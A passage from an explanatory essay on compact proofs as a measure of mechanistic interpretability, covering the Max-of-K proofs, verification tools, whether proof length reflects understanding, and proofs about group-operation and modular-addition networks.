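Even the full check may not be enough. Suppose a network uses these vectors to represent different features of its input, and it reads one feature with a strength of 1 while 99 others are active at the same strength. Some overlaps are positive and others negative, so they mostly cancel, and the total interference is typically about 0.3. A proof that uses only the fact that no overlap exceeds 0.17 has to allow for interference of 99 × 0.17, or about 17, which is far more than the signal. It can guarantee a correct reading only if at most five other features are active.

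Gross proposes to fix this by choosing the vectors systematically. Kerdock codes, a type of error-correcting code, give more than 10,000 vectors in 1,024 dimensions whose overlaps are all 0, 1/32 or −1/32. A proof then only has to show that the vectors come from this construction, and it can allow for 31 other active features instead of five. To cover all 99, it would still have to show that the overlaps partly cancel.

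### Replacing the remainder with random noise

Researchers can test whether a remainder has structure by replacing it with random numbers that have similar statistics. If the real remainder behaves like the random numbers, it probably has no pattern, and a loose bound reflects the difficulty of proving a tighter one. If it behaves differently, it has structure that the explanation missed.

When Gross's team tried this on their main Max-of-K network, the error bound for the real remainder was about four standard deviations worse than for random noise, so the remainder has some structure. The team thought this was probably because the largest of four random numbers is rarely small, so training puts much more weight on getting large numbers right. In principle, a proof could use this by bounding the errors for large and small numbers separately.

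The team also had very preliminary results from other small networks, including one for modular addition. As they made the explanations more compact, the bounds loosened steeply, and in much the same way whether they replaced the remainder with random noise or made worst-case assumptions about it. This suggested to them that only a narrow range of explanations leaves a remainder that is noise but cannot be proven harmless. If that holds more widely, most loose bounds point to something the explanation has missed.

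### Whether proof is too strict a standard

ARC drew a different lesson from the Max-of-K work. It thinks provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks because proof is "too strict". A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network could interact, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each possible interaction adds an error term, and assuming the worst about every term loosens the bound.

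One of ARC's examples is an image-recognition network in which a neuron that detects curves feeds into a later curve detector. The weights between the two seem to explain what the later neuron does, but a proof would also have to rule out an "anti-curve" neuron elsewhere that cancels the first one's effect. Researchers normally assume there is no such neuron unless somebody finds one, and a proof can't rest on that assumption. Gross gave Filan a similar example. To prove that a person will grow, one has to explain how growth works and also show that nothing in the body acts like a poison that kills in tiny doses.

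Proving that something has no structure is hard in other fields too. The digits of π appear to be evenly distributed, and treating them as random gives the estimate that a tenth are zeros, but nobody has proved it. If large networks are similar, a correct explanation could give a very loose bound. ARC therefore prefers to estimate the error terms. Its estimate for the Max-of-K network, which roughly follows the reasoning of the cubic proof, is much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are. Since the explanation is nearly the same, much of the cubic proof's looseness probably comes from assuming worst-case errors.

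Gross and colleagues reply that the difficulties with proofs come from difficulties in understanding networks. But they also speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why random errors do not compound. In those cases, further study of the network would not tighten the bound, so a loose bound would be a poor guide to whether researchers had missed something.

Gross's other answer is to change the network. He told Filan that he was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress noise that serves no function, so that proofs become possible. Noise from circuits that matter elsewhere in the network is harder to handle, because it can't simply be set to zero. For that noise, he suggested rearranging the network so that whatever happens to work on average is made to work systematically, as with the vectors above. He had not yet found any fundamental obstacle to scaling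 proofs up in this way.

Gross did not, however, expect compact proofs with useful bounds for large models as companies deploy them. He thought the most one could do was run the model on the data and skip a few near-duplicates, such as the same word with different capitalisation. He and ARC therefore largely agree about existing large networks. Gross still sees a chance for proofs where the stakes are high enough to justify changing the model. A tight bound would then show how well researchers understand the modified network, which might work differently from the original.

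### Precision and cost in verification tools

Neural network verification involves the same trade-off between tight bounds and computation. Interval bound propagation, one of the least computationally demanding methods, replaces each number with a range and calculates the range of possible results. It doesn't record how the numbers are related. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but the method treats the two copies of x as independent and gives a range from −2 to 2.

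More precise methods keep some of these relationships. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that certifies, for example, that an attention head will still attend most to the same token if the network's internal representation of the input changes slightly. The method writes the possible values as polynomials with shared variables. Multiplying two polynomials produces new terms. Keeping all of them gives the exact product, and keeping none gives interval bound propagation. The paper reports that keeping 16 is enough for almost exact results.

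In the first layer of a small transformer, the number of cases the method certified matched the number in which an intensive search found no counterexample, so the bound was not measurably loose. CROWN, an established verification method that uses linear approximations, certified about 28 percentage points fewer cases on average.

Some of the gain in precision comes from a simple fact about attention weights, which is that they add up to 1. Suppose a verifier has established these ranges for three weights:

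| Weight | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Taken separately, the ranges allow the first and second weights to both be 0.5, so they don't prove that the first is the largest. But attention weights must add up to 1, and the lowest values in the three ranges already do, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This reasoning works for any attention head, whatever the network has learned. Researchers can therefore tighten a bound by making better use of the architecture, without learning more about the particular network.

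The results are looser for larger models. On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), Zhang and colleagues certified 41.1% of cases, while the search found no counterexample in 90.9%. If the certificates are valid, the true figure lies between the two, so the tightness is at least 0.45. Each sample took about 2,700 seconds. The guarantees also cover much less than those for Max-of-K, because they apply only to small changes around individual inputs, typically 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token in the main experiments.

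Beyond the first layer, the published certificates also rely on an error estimate from sampling, which the researchers multiply by 1.5 or 2 for safety. They found no counterexamples in 450 tests. They also provide a fully proved alternative, but its bounds are looser. The published certificates for deeper layers are therefore strong evidence, but they do not meet the standard of proof that Gross and his co-authors set for Max-of-K.

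## Whether short, tight proofs show understanding

If researchers can tighten many bounds using facts that are true of every transformer, such as attention weights adding up to 1, a good score is weak evidence that anybody understands a particular network.

Gross and colleagues write that shorter proofs "seem to require and provide more mechanistic understanding". Gross made a stronger claim in conversation with Filan, calling the task of finding proofs of reasonable size "understanding-complete". "Complete" is a term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would solve every other problem in the class.

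### The argument

The reasoning from a good score to understanding has three steps:

1. A proof that beats the no-understanding baseline has to use some structure in the network.
2. A person can read that structure off the proof.
3. Knowing the structure is understanding how the network works.

The baseline runs the network once for each input it counts as correct. A proof that beats the baseline must show that the network is correct on some inputs using less compute than one run each, so it has to infer the network's behaviour on them from something other than separate runs. The basis for that inference could be a feature of the architecture, a better algorithm or even cryptography, rather than anything the network learned. A proof may also be unreadable, or readable but no help in seeing why the network works.

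None of this would matter much if people wrote all the proofs, because people mostly write proofs from what they already know. But in their slides, Gibson and colleagues give optimisation and automation as the first two reasons for wanting a metric. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. Gross and his co-authors claim that proof length "avoids trivial Goodharting". It does defeat the tricks they had in mind, such as offering the whole network as its own explanation, but a strong optimiser would search for others.

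### The evidence from Max-of-K

Gross and colleagues claim that short proofs both require and provide understanding, and they give an example of each. They had trouble shortening the proof for the copying table, the only large table that all their proofs multiply out, because they did not fully understand how the network copies 64 different tokens using matrices only 32 wide. The direct path is their example of a proof providing understanding. Replacing every row of its table with the average row hardly changed the bound, so the direct path must depend very little on the query token.

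Neither example is strong evidence. The researchers knew what the copying table does and had confirmed it entry by entry. They lacked a quick way to check it, which could mean they were missing an algorithm as easily as an insight. For the direct path, their own plot of the table already shows the pattern as vertical bands. The proof confirmed the pattern and showed how much it mattered.

Gross and his colleagues also interpreted a network first and then wrote proofs from the interpretation. This is good evidence that understanding helps people write short proofs, but weaker evidence that a reader of the proof would come to understand the network. They list as a limitation that the proofs "did not lead to qualitatively novel insights". In conversation with Filan, Gross was more positive about later work on networks that do modular addition, where a colleague found a symmetry in a part that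 earlier studies had not analyzed.

A more direct test would be to give the proof to people who had never seen the network and ask them to predict its mistakes. The Max-of-K paper reports no such test.

### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

The paper's quantitative evidence is a correlation between proof length and unexplained dimensionality. To compute unexplained dimensionality, Gross and colleagues divide the network's computation into parts whose workings the proof uses and "black boxes", whose outputs it looks up. A black box that takes one of n possible inputs and returns m numbers adds n × m to the total.

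The brute-force proof treats the whole network as one black box. It takes one of 64⁴ sequences and returns 64 logits, so the count is 64⁴ × 64 = 2³⁰. The cubic proof looks up five tables instead:

| Table | Size | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores by token | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |
| What the head copies from each token | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |
| Direct path | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |
| Attention scores by position | 64 × 4 | 256 |
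| What the head copies from each position | 4 × 64 | 256 |
| Total | | 12,800 |

The count is 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two. An explanation can lower it by describing a table with fewer numbers. If the attention scores had only one component, the explanation would need 128 numbers instead of 4,096, with 64 for the query tokens and 64 for the tokens they are compared with.

The network has only 8,320 weights, which together with the architecture determine its output on every input. Someone who knows only the architecture can therefore describe the network with fewer free numbers than the cubic proof leaves unexplained. The proof's unexplained dimensionality is higher because it counts the 4,096 entries of each large table as if they could take any values, although matrices of width 32 cannot produce most such tables. So unexplained dimensionality measures how much a proof looks up, which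 is different from how much its author doesn't know.

Part of the correlation between proof length and unexplained dimensionality holds by construction. A proof needs at least one operation for each unexplained number it looks up, so one that leaves 2³⁰ numbers unexplained must take at least 2³⁰ operations.

The converse does not necessarily hold. The brute-force proof with caching goes through every sequence but needs only the same five tables, so by the published definition it should also leave about 12,800 numbers unexplained. Yet it is much longer than the cubic proof, especially for long inputs. The correlation is therefore not true purely by definition, and it can fail badly.

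The published results also give only weak evidence that proofs leaving fewer numbers unexplained are shorter. Apart from brute force, every proof in the main table leaves between 2¹² and 2¹⁴ numbers unexplained. Among the sub-cubic strategies, those that leave fewer numbers unexplained are no shorter. Two of the three at 2¹² take about 2²² operations, while six of the seven at 2¹³ take about 2²¹. Most of the trend comes from the gaps between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic proofs as a group. Gross and colleagues call the correlation suggestive, which seems fair.

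### A trick that doubles the bound

The mean-plus-difference trick doubles the average sub-cubic bound for four numbers while keeping the proof about the same length. Its algebra doesn't show how a network finds the largest number, so the trick seems to tighten the bound without adding any understanding of the network.

The best reply is that the trick helps only if one component barely varies along the axis being averaged over. If it changes by at most ε along that axis, the resulting limit is within ε of the true value. The doubled bound therefore reflects a fact about the network. Gross and colleagues add that researchers usually use the same trick to separate the effects of tokens and positions. They group the average position vector with the tokens and count only deviations from it as effects of position. Interpretability researchers treat that separation as part of an explanation, so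 it would be odd to dismiss the same algebra as bookkeeping elsewhere.

This reply works, but it shows that the proof provides understanding, not that finding it requires any. There are only a few places to apply the trick and a few axes to average over, so a program could try them all and keep the best bound. The score would be the same, since it doesn't count search. A person could then infer the fact from which version gave the best bound.

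It is also a small fact, which one could learn by measuring how much each column of a table varies. Doubling the bound doesn't mean anyone understands the network twice as well. For twenty numbers, the same trick adds much less to the bound, although it uses the same kind of fact about the same kind of network.

### Caching and the order of multiplication

Storing tables for reuse makes the cubic proof far shorter, and changing the order of multiplication can also save a lot of computation. Let A be a 64 × 32 matrix, B a 32 × 64 matrix and x a list of 64 numbers. Computing (AB)x takes 135,168 multiplications, while computing A(Bx) gives the same result with 4,096. Both savings are available for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network.

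The architecture is arguably part of how a network works, so someone who knows that the logits depend linearly on the attention head's average knows something about the network. But that knowledge applies equally to all 151 trained networks and to an untrained one, whereas the aim was to explain what training produced.

Besides letting the baseline use the same caching, one can run a proof strategy on untrained networks. Brute force with caching gives the exact accuracy of every network, so its perfect tightness can't be evidence about any of them. By contrast, Gross told Filan that the cubic proof's only insight is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token, and that the proof treats everything else as error. If a network doesn't work that way, the error is large and the bound should be poor.

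Architecture can also shorten proofs about much larger models. Gross expected compact proofs to be easier to write for the language model DeepSeek-V3 than for some other models of its size, because it uses only about 40 billion of its 600–700 billion parameters on each piece of text. This makes even a brute-force proof about 15 times shorter, without anyone having studied the weights. A fair comparison therefore has to recalculate the brute-force baseline for each architecture.

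### Certificates that don't explain

Mathematicians have long known proofs that are quick to check and hard to learn from. In 1990 Herbert Wilf and Doron Zeilberger published a method for proving identities about sums. Take the fact that the binomial coefficients C(n, k), added up over all k, come to 2ⁿ. Let F(n, k) = C(n, k)/2ⁿ, so that the claim is that F sums to 1 for every n. The whole proof is then one short formula, the certificate:

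R(n, k) = −k / (2(n + 1 − k)).

To check it, set G(n, k) = R(n, k) × F(n, k) and confirm by routine algebra that

F(n + 1, k) − F(n, k) = G(n, k + 1) − G(n, k).

When we add this up over all k, each term on the right cancels against the next, leaving 0, so the sum of F is the same for n + 1 as for n. The sum is 1 for n = 0, so it is 1 for every n.

This is a complete proof, and a computer can find the certificate. But most people would learn more from a counting argument, which also shows why the identity is true. A set of n things has 2ⁿ subsets, because each thing is either in or out. C(n, k) counts the subsets of size k, so adding C(n, k) over all k gives 2ⁿ.

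A search for short proofs about networks might produce something similar. Filan imagined training a model to do well on a compact-proof benchmark, then reading one of its proofs and feeling "unenlightened". Gross accepted that this could happen, but replied that a short enough proof would at least establish that an explanation exists. The remaining problem would be translating between "the language of math" and the language of a person's brain. He thought the proof might have to be very short, and that it might help to separate the part about what an idealised network does from the part showing that the real network matches it.

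There is a precedent for such a translation. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, after searching for about eight days. The proof was short but very hard to follow, and mathematicians later reworked it into a form that people could understand. The reworking took further effort by experts, and nobody could have judged how much from the length of the original proof.

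A search produces the table of gaps in the sub-cubic proofs, but a reader can see what each entry means. The scoring rule does not require a certificate to be this readable.

### Checks that use chance

The proofs so far are certain. Allowing even a tiny chance of error changes the scores completely.

The simplest probabilistic method is to test the network on random inputs. By the earlier hand count, the cubic proof's 2²⁵ operations are enough for 512 runs. If the network's accuracy were below 0.973, its chance of getting all 512 random sequences right would be less than 0.973⁵¹², or about one in a million. A network with an accuracy of 0.9992 passes this test about two-thirds of the time. For the same computation, sampling will therefore usually support a bound of 0.973, with about a one-in-a-million risk of error, while the cubic proof gives 0.953. Sampling requires no understanding of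 the network, and the number of runs it needs doesn't grow with the number of possible inputs.

A second example applies directly to the copying table. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a quick way to check a matrix product. Suppose a proof includes a table C and the claim that C = AB. The checker picks a list x of random numbers, each from a million possible values, and compares A(Bx) with Cx. If C is wrong anywhere, the chance that the two results match is at most one in a million.

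For the tables in the Max-of-K network, the random check takes 8,192 multiplications, compared with 131,072 for multiplying A by B. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 768, it takes about 750 times fewer multiplications than the full product. The program must still look at every entry of the table, but the check removes the v²d term that remains in all the sub-cubic proofs. The paper used that term as its example of missing understanding hindering a shorter proof, yet the random check removes it without adding to anyone's understanding of how the network copies.

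In 2014, Ivan Korec and Jiří Wiedermann published a version that doesn't rely on chance. The checker uses x = (1, M, M², M³, …) for a very large M. If the entries are whole numbers, or whole multiples of some smallest unit, errors in different columns can't cancel, so the check is conclusive. It needs no more multiplications than the random version, but the numbers run to thousands of digits for a large enough table. A measure that counts each multiplication as one operation, however long the numbers are, would give this proof an excellent score.

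Gross would like to relax the standard of proof. When Filan suggested sampling entries of a matrix product instead of bounding them all, Gross called it a "great approach" and said he had been looking for someone to work on it. He imagines using proofs for the structured parts of a network and sampling for the parts that look random. But allowing sampling changes the baseline from the line between 0% and brute force to the result of testing the network, which is very hard to beat for average accuracy.

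### Proofs that reveal nothing

The most extreme case is the succinct proof system from cryptography, which lets someone who has run a long computation convince others of the result with a short string. The string is often only a few hundred bytes, and checking it takes milliseconds, far less than repeating the computation. In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues used such a system for evaluations of machine-learning models. It lets a developer show that a model with secret weights reached a stated score on a dataset without revealing anything else about the weights.

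Applying this to brute force for four numbers would give a perfect bound. The check would take perhaps a few million machine operations, plus the work of reading the weights, so it would probably be shorter than the cubic proof. Making the string takes far more work than the brute-force run, but the measure doesn't count the work of searching for a proof. The result would sit near the top left of the plot, and people could learn less from it as the cryptography improved.

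One important limit is that somebody has to carry out the computation first. Nobody can run brute force for twenty numbers, so nobody can make a succinct proof of its result, and a structured argument is still the only way to get a bound that is certain. But one could then wrap the cubic program in a succinct proof too. Every bound that anyone can compute would take about the same effort to check, and proof length would no longer distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

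### Which rules exclude which cases

Requiring checking time to be linear in a proof's length rules out one-word proofs in Coq, but not succinct proofs, which are quick to check by design. The ordinary meaning of "proof" excludes them, because it requires a statement to be true if the checker accepts its proof. For succinct proofs of this kind, strings that the checker would accept as proofs of false statements usually exist, and security depends on nobody being able to find one.

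| Case | Why it scores well | Rule that removes the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-plus-difference trick | One component barely varies | None needed, since the gain reflects a fact about the network |
| Caching and reordering | Inputs share work, whatever the weights | Give the baseline the same methods |
| Random sampling | A few hundred runs speak for all inputs | Require certainty |
| Freivalds' check | Random numbers expose a wrong table | Require certainty |
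| Check with very long numbers | Each operation counts once, however long the numbers | Fix the length of the numbers |
| Succinct proof | The checker relies on cryptography | Require that only true statements can pass |
| Opaque certificate | Checking is easier than finding | No good rule known |

With these rules, a narrower form of the Goodharting claim still holds. Conditions that one can state in advance and a machine can enforce rule out most of the tricks. But requiring certainty also excludes the sampling arguments that Gross hopes will help with larger networks.

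Opaque certificates are harder to exclude. Limiting their size would not help, because the Wilf–Zeilberger certificate is tiny. Penalizing the search for a certificate would also penalize the time researchers spend studying a network, which the score is supposed to reward.

### When a proof explains

Philosophers of mathematics have tried to say what separates a proof that explains from one that only convinces. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of its subject, so that changing the property but keeping the idea of the proof gives a different theorem. The subset argument meets this standard, because if each thing could be in one of three states instead of two, the same reasoning would give 3ⁿ.

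In the Max-of-K network, the obvious property is that attention rises with the size of a number, and the sub-cubic proofs depend on it. If attention fell with size instead, the same argument with the order reversed would show that a network outputs the smallest number. The cubic proof looks up every attention score without using this pattern. By Steiner's standard, the shorter proofs explain more, even though their bounds are much looser. This is consistent with the claim that shortening a proof takes understanding.

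In 1981, Philip Kitcher held that explanation consists in deriving many conclusions from a few patterns of argument. Gross told Filan that the methods for bounding errors in the Max-of-K proofs turned up again, "exactly the same", in proofs about other small networks. By Kitcher's standard, that would make error-bounding the most explanatory part of the work, though Gross himself called it fiddly and "somewhat lacking insight".

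Bounding the error takes up nearly all of a proof's length, which makes length an awkward measure of understanding. When Filan asked how much of a proof explains what the network does and how much deals with error terms, Gross said essentially all of it was error terms. In the proofs about networks that learn group operations (a generalisation of modular addition), working out what the idealised network achieves takes very little computation, but showing that the real network is close to it takes as much computation as several runs of the network.

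Gross defends the measure by distinguishing how it is possible to compute the answer at all from how this particular network computes it. Proof length mostly reflects the second. That is legitimate to measure, but a researcher could come to understand the first much better and barely change the score.

### Explanatory virtues

Proof length also gets a mixed result when judged by general criteria for good scientific explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collected such criteria from four traditions in the philosophy of science and used them to judge interpretability methods. They concluded that compact proofs are a promising approach that takes many of these criteria into account. The tightness of the bound stands for accuracy and the length of the proof for simplicity, and they think a useful bound generally requires explaining the network's actual mechanism.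 Jaburi contributed to the Max-of-K proofs and co-wrote a later paper on compact proofs, so he is not an independent judge.

Their claim about mechanisms is too strong without the rules above, because caching, for example, gives a perfect bound without explaining what the network learned. Proof length is also only loosely related to simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define simplicity in three ways: the number of entities an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. Proof length is none of these. The brute-force program is a few lines of code, so it is very simple by the second and third definitions, but its trace is the longest of all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the right measure of simplicity as an open question for the field.

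Another of their virtues comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who says that a good explanation is hard to vary. They make this precise by scoring an explanation E as

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E,

and calling E hard to vary if no small change improves the score. This catches explanations with parts that do no work. It doesn't catch opaque certificates. Almost any small change to the Wilf–Zeilberger formula ruins the proof, and an optimiser that searches for the best certificate will stop at exactly the kind of peak that the definition describes.

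Fruitfulness is more useful here. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as an explanation's success on data that was not available when it was devised. The Max-of-K work does well by this standard, because the strategies that Gross and colleagues developed from one network also gave substantial bounds for 754 others. Unlike a succinct proof, the explanation also predicts that a network will go wrong on near ties and on sequences of very small numbers.

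Gross expects shorter proofs to be more fruitful. He told Filan that the more compact a proof is, the less it matters whether its theorem is exactly what one cares about. Suppose one proves only that a second model, which nobody fully trusts, labels the first model's outputs as safe. A compact enough proof would still identify the parts of the first model that matter most for that label, and he hopes these would largely be the parts that matter for real safety. Filan doubted that such a theorem would help with outputs that only look good. Gross answered that knowing why an output looks good makes it easier to tell whether it is good. He based his optimism on a general link between compression and generalisation. The Max-of-K proofs did not test this link, since they all concern the same claim about accuracy.

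## Using the frontier to compare explanations of other networks

All the Max-of-K proofs start from the same explanation of the network. To test whether proofs can show that one explanation is better than another, researchers need a network with more than one proposed explanation. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied a network that two earlier teams had interpreted differently.

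### Rival explanations of a network that combines permutations

Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, called permutations. Doing one permutation after another has the same effect as some single permutation, so the 120 permutations form a group, known as S₅. The network receives two permutations, x and y, and must output their combination, xy. It has 120² = 14,400 possible inputs.

Unlike the Max-of-K networks, this one has a hidden layer, with 128 neurons. Each neuron has a left weight for every possible x, a right weight for every possible y and an output weight for every possible answer z. The logit for z is

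logit(z) = bias(z) + Σ out(z) × ReLU( left(x) + right(y) ), summed over the neurons.

ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai and colleagues explained such networks using representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. They found that each neuron's weights come from one representation. They proposed that the network multiplies the matrices for x and y and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer, but they did not work out how the ReLUs do the multiplication.

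Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), found that each neuron's left and right weights are nearly constant on certain batches of permutations, called cosets, so the two weights cancel when xy belongs to a particular set, such as the permutations that move the second object to fifth place. For other inputs the neuron can be active, and when it is, it raises the logits of the answers outside that set. With enough neurons and enough different sets, the right answer gets the highest logit.

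Wu and colleagues found that both descriptions fit every network they examined, but argued that neither explains how the neurons work together. For example, the coset account doesn't determine how active a neuron is when xy lies outside its set. The network would perform badly if the two weights also nearly cancelled for many of those inputs.

Their own explanation adds a geometric pattern. In the simplest case, the network uses five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, much like the four corners of a tetrahedron in three. The matrix ρ(x) for a permutation x makes the five vectors change places in the same way that x rearranges the five objects. Each ordered pair of vectors, b and b′, has its own neuron or group of neurons. Up to scale, they compute

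logit(z) = −Σ ( b · ρ(z)b′ ) × ReLU( b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′ ), summed over all 25 pairs,

where a is one fixed vector that all these neurons share. A trained network contains several such circuits, with different sets of vectors.

Because ρ(x) and ρ(y) only make the vectors change places, one can relabel the vectors without changing the sum. It then becomes

logit(z) = −Σ ( b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ ) × ReLU( a · (b − b′) ),

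where x⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes x. For the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves every object where it is. The terms in which b and b′ are the same vector vanish, because the ReLU is 0. In the others, b · b′ is negative, so they raise the logit. For a wrong answer, the matrix moves some b′ onto a different vector b. The dot product is then as large as it can be, and the term lowers the logit.

The relabelled formula also shows that x and y affect the logits only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹. A network that followed the formula exactly would therefore have the same margin between the correct logit and the next highest on every input, so running it on one input would be enough to check all 14,400.

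### From explanation to bound

Wu and colleagues wrote one proof program for the coset explanation and one for their own. Both work in four steps.

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate a lower limit on the right answer's lead in the idealised network.
3. For each input, calculate an upper limit on how much the real network could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

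With m neurons and n permutations, brute force computes n logits from m neurons for each of n² inputs, so its length grows as mn³. The two proofs also go through all n² inputs, but they don't compute the real network's logits for every answer. For each input, the program calculates the hidden values of the real and the idealised network and measures the distance between them. Multiplying this distance by the largest norm of any output weight vector gives an upper bound on how much the difference can change any logit. Similar terms cover differences in the output weights and biases. The length of each proof grows as mn².

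The explanation enters the program as a certificate that labels each neuron with its representation and vectors. A wrong label can loosen the bound but can't make it invalid. An automated clustering method finds the labels. This step is unreliable, so the researchers ran it several times per network and kept the labels that gave the best bound. Proof length doesn't include the search for labels, so the repeated runs don't increase it.

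### Which explanation gave the better proofs

The researchers trained 100 networks on S₅. Brute force took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and gave an average accuracy of 100%. The proof from the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and gave an average bound of 50.4%. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. The coset proof gave a bound of 0% for every network.

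The measure therefore separates the two explanations clearly. The lengths of both proofs grow at the same rate, but only one gives a bound above 0%. A proof that simply states that accuracy is at least 0% dominates the coset proof, which reaches the same bound with much more arithmetic.

The new explanation also slightly beats the no-understanding baseline on average. In 0.75 seconds, brute force could check about a third of the inputs and prove a bound of 34%. This comparison uses running time, which Wu and colleagues measured instead of counting operations. By a hand count, producing the logits for all 14,400 inputs takes about 440 million operations, which a laptop processor can do in well under a second. The measured times therefore probably include a lot of overhead, and the reduction in operations could be much larger than threefold.

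One could object that the same people wrote both programs and understood their own explanation better. They acknowledge that some worst-case assumptions in the coset program may have been stronger than necessary. The coset account doesn't mention the biases, which are large in practice, so to accommodate it they trained extra networks without biases, but the bounds were still vacuous. For one network they plotted, the coset program showed that the idealised version gave the right answer a lead, but the possible reduction in that lead was far larger than the lead itself.

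Wu and colleagues didn't write a separate program for the account by Chughtai and colleagues, which leaves the ReLU step unexplained and so offers no obvious way to avoid running that step on every input. The experiment therefore compares the new explanation with one worked-out rival, which scores the same as no explanation even though its observations about the weights are correct. Wu and colleagues conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against it.

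Interventions, the more usual test, could not determine whether the coset account was correct. Stander and colleagues had altered their networks in several ways and found results that fitted that account. Wu's team made the same changes to networks that do addition modulo 53. These networks can't use the coset method, because 53 is prime and the group therefore has no suitable cosets.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
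|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right inputs' weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The changes had much the same effect on both kinds of network, so passing these tests is not good evidence that a network uses cosets.

### The networks where the bound failed

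Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor bounds and found that many did not fit the new explanation. In some, the vector a varied across neurons, and in others, neurons for some of the pairs of vectors were missing. One or both problems affected 45 of the 100 networks. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%, which accounts for the entire overall average of 50.4% (0.55 × 91.7%), so the bounds for the 45 must have been almost exactly 0.

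This match is partly built in, because the program checks for a shared vector and its argument needs every pair. But the networks without a shared vector also had a higher loss and larger weights, neither of which the proof checks, so they seem to have learned something different. The researchers say they discovered that their understanding was incomplete by trying and failing to get bounds. The two older descriptions fitted all 100 networks, so they did not reveal the difference. Working on a proof therefore led to a new finding here, which it had not clearly done for Max-of-K.

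The bound was sometimes loose even where the explanation fitted. If 45 of the 55 networks had bounds between 95% and 100%, the bounds for the other ten must have averaged between 54% and 77%.

The method worked less well on other groups. On S₄, the 24 permutations of four objects, 48% of the networks did not fit the explanation. On A₅, a group of 60 permutations of five objects, 78% did not, mostly because pairs were missing. The method still gave non-vacuous bounds for some networks on each group. The researchers also tried two ways to bound the log-loss on S₅, but neither gave a meaningful result.

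The new explanation solved a puzzle unrelated to the bound. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same size. The first requires a set of only five vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the second requires ten vectors and 100 neurons. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest set gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learn them. This is good evidence of understanding, but proof length and bound tightness don't reflect it.

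### Why a list of outputs compresses nothing

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The main network is a small transformer whose attention always weights both numbers equally. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) with a hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons does the rest of the computation.

Earlier researchers had explained everything except this layer. For each of a few frequencies k (multiples of 2π/59), the network represents a number a as a point on a circle at angle ka. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point at angle k(a + b)/2, multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that the hidden layer doubles this angle to k(a + b) and that the network then compares the result with kc for each possible answer c. They established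 the doubling by running the layer on every input and looking at the outputs.

The list of outputs accurately describes what the layer does, but it doesn't shorten a proof, because checking it requires running the layer on all 59² = 3,481 inputs. Each run multiplies a list of 128 numbers by the 512 neurons' input weights, which takes 65,536 multiplications. That is about 228 million in total, and the total grows with every additional input. Reading each of those weights once takes only 65,536 steps. Yip and colleagues therefore call the list a "null interpretation".

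Without the ReLUs, one could multiply the matrices together, so ten 100 × 100 matrices in a row would take 10,000 numbers to describe instead of 100,000.

### Reading the layer as an integral

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in the hidden layer works mainly at one frequency. Its input weights form a wave shifted by some angle φ, called its phase, and its output weights form a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. For each frequency, the neurons' combined contribution to the logit for c is proportional to

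Σ w × ReLU( ±cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ) ) × cos(kc + 2φ),

where w is the neuron's weight in the sum and the sign depends on a − b. With infinitely many neurons covering every phase, the sum would become an integral with a simple value:

∫ ReLU( ±cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ) ) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos( k(a + b − c) ).

The right-hand side is largest when c = a + b, the correct answer. The real layer approximates the integral with boxes under the curve, one per neuron.

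The proof bounds the error of this approximation without running the layer. It splits ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 part integrates to 0 and is linear, so a table can describe it. In the |x| part, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so at a distance r from a neuron's phase, the curve differs from the height of that neuron's box by at most 2r. Summing this over all the boxes bounds the total error. A second term covers the small differences between the output phases and 2φ. Neither calculation uses a, b or c, so one result holds for every input, and the work grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

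The errors below are relative to the average size of the integral. A bound of 1 or more would be vacuous.

| Frequency | True error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
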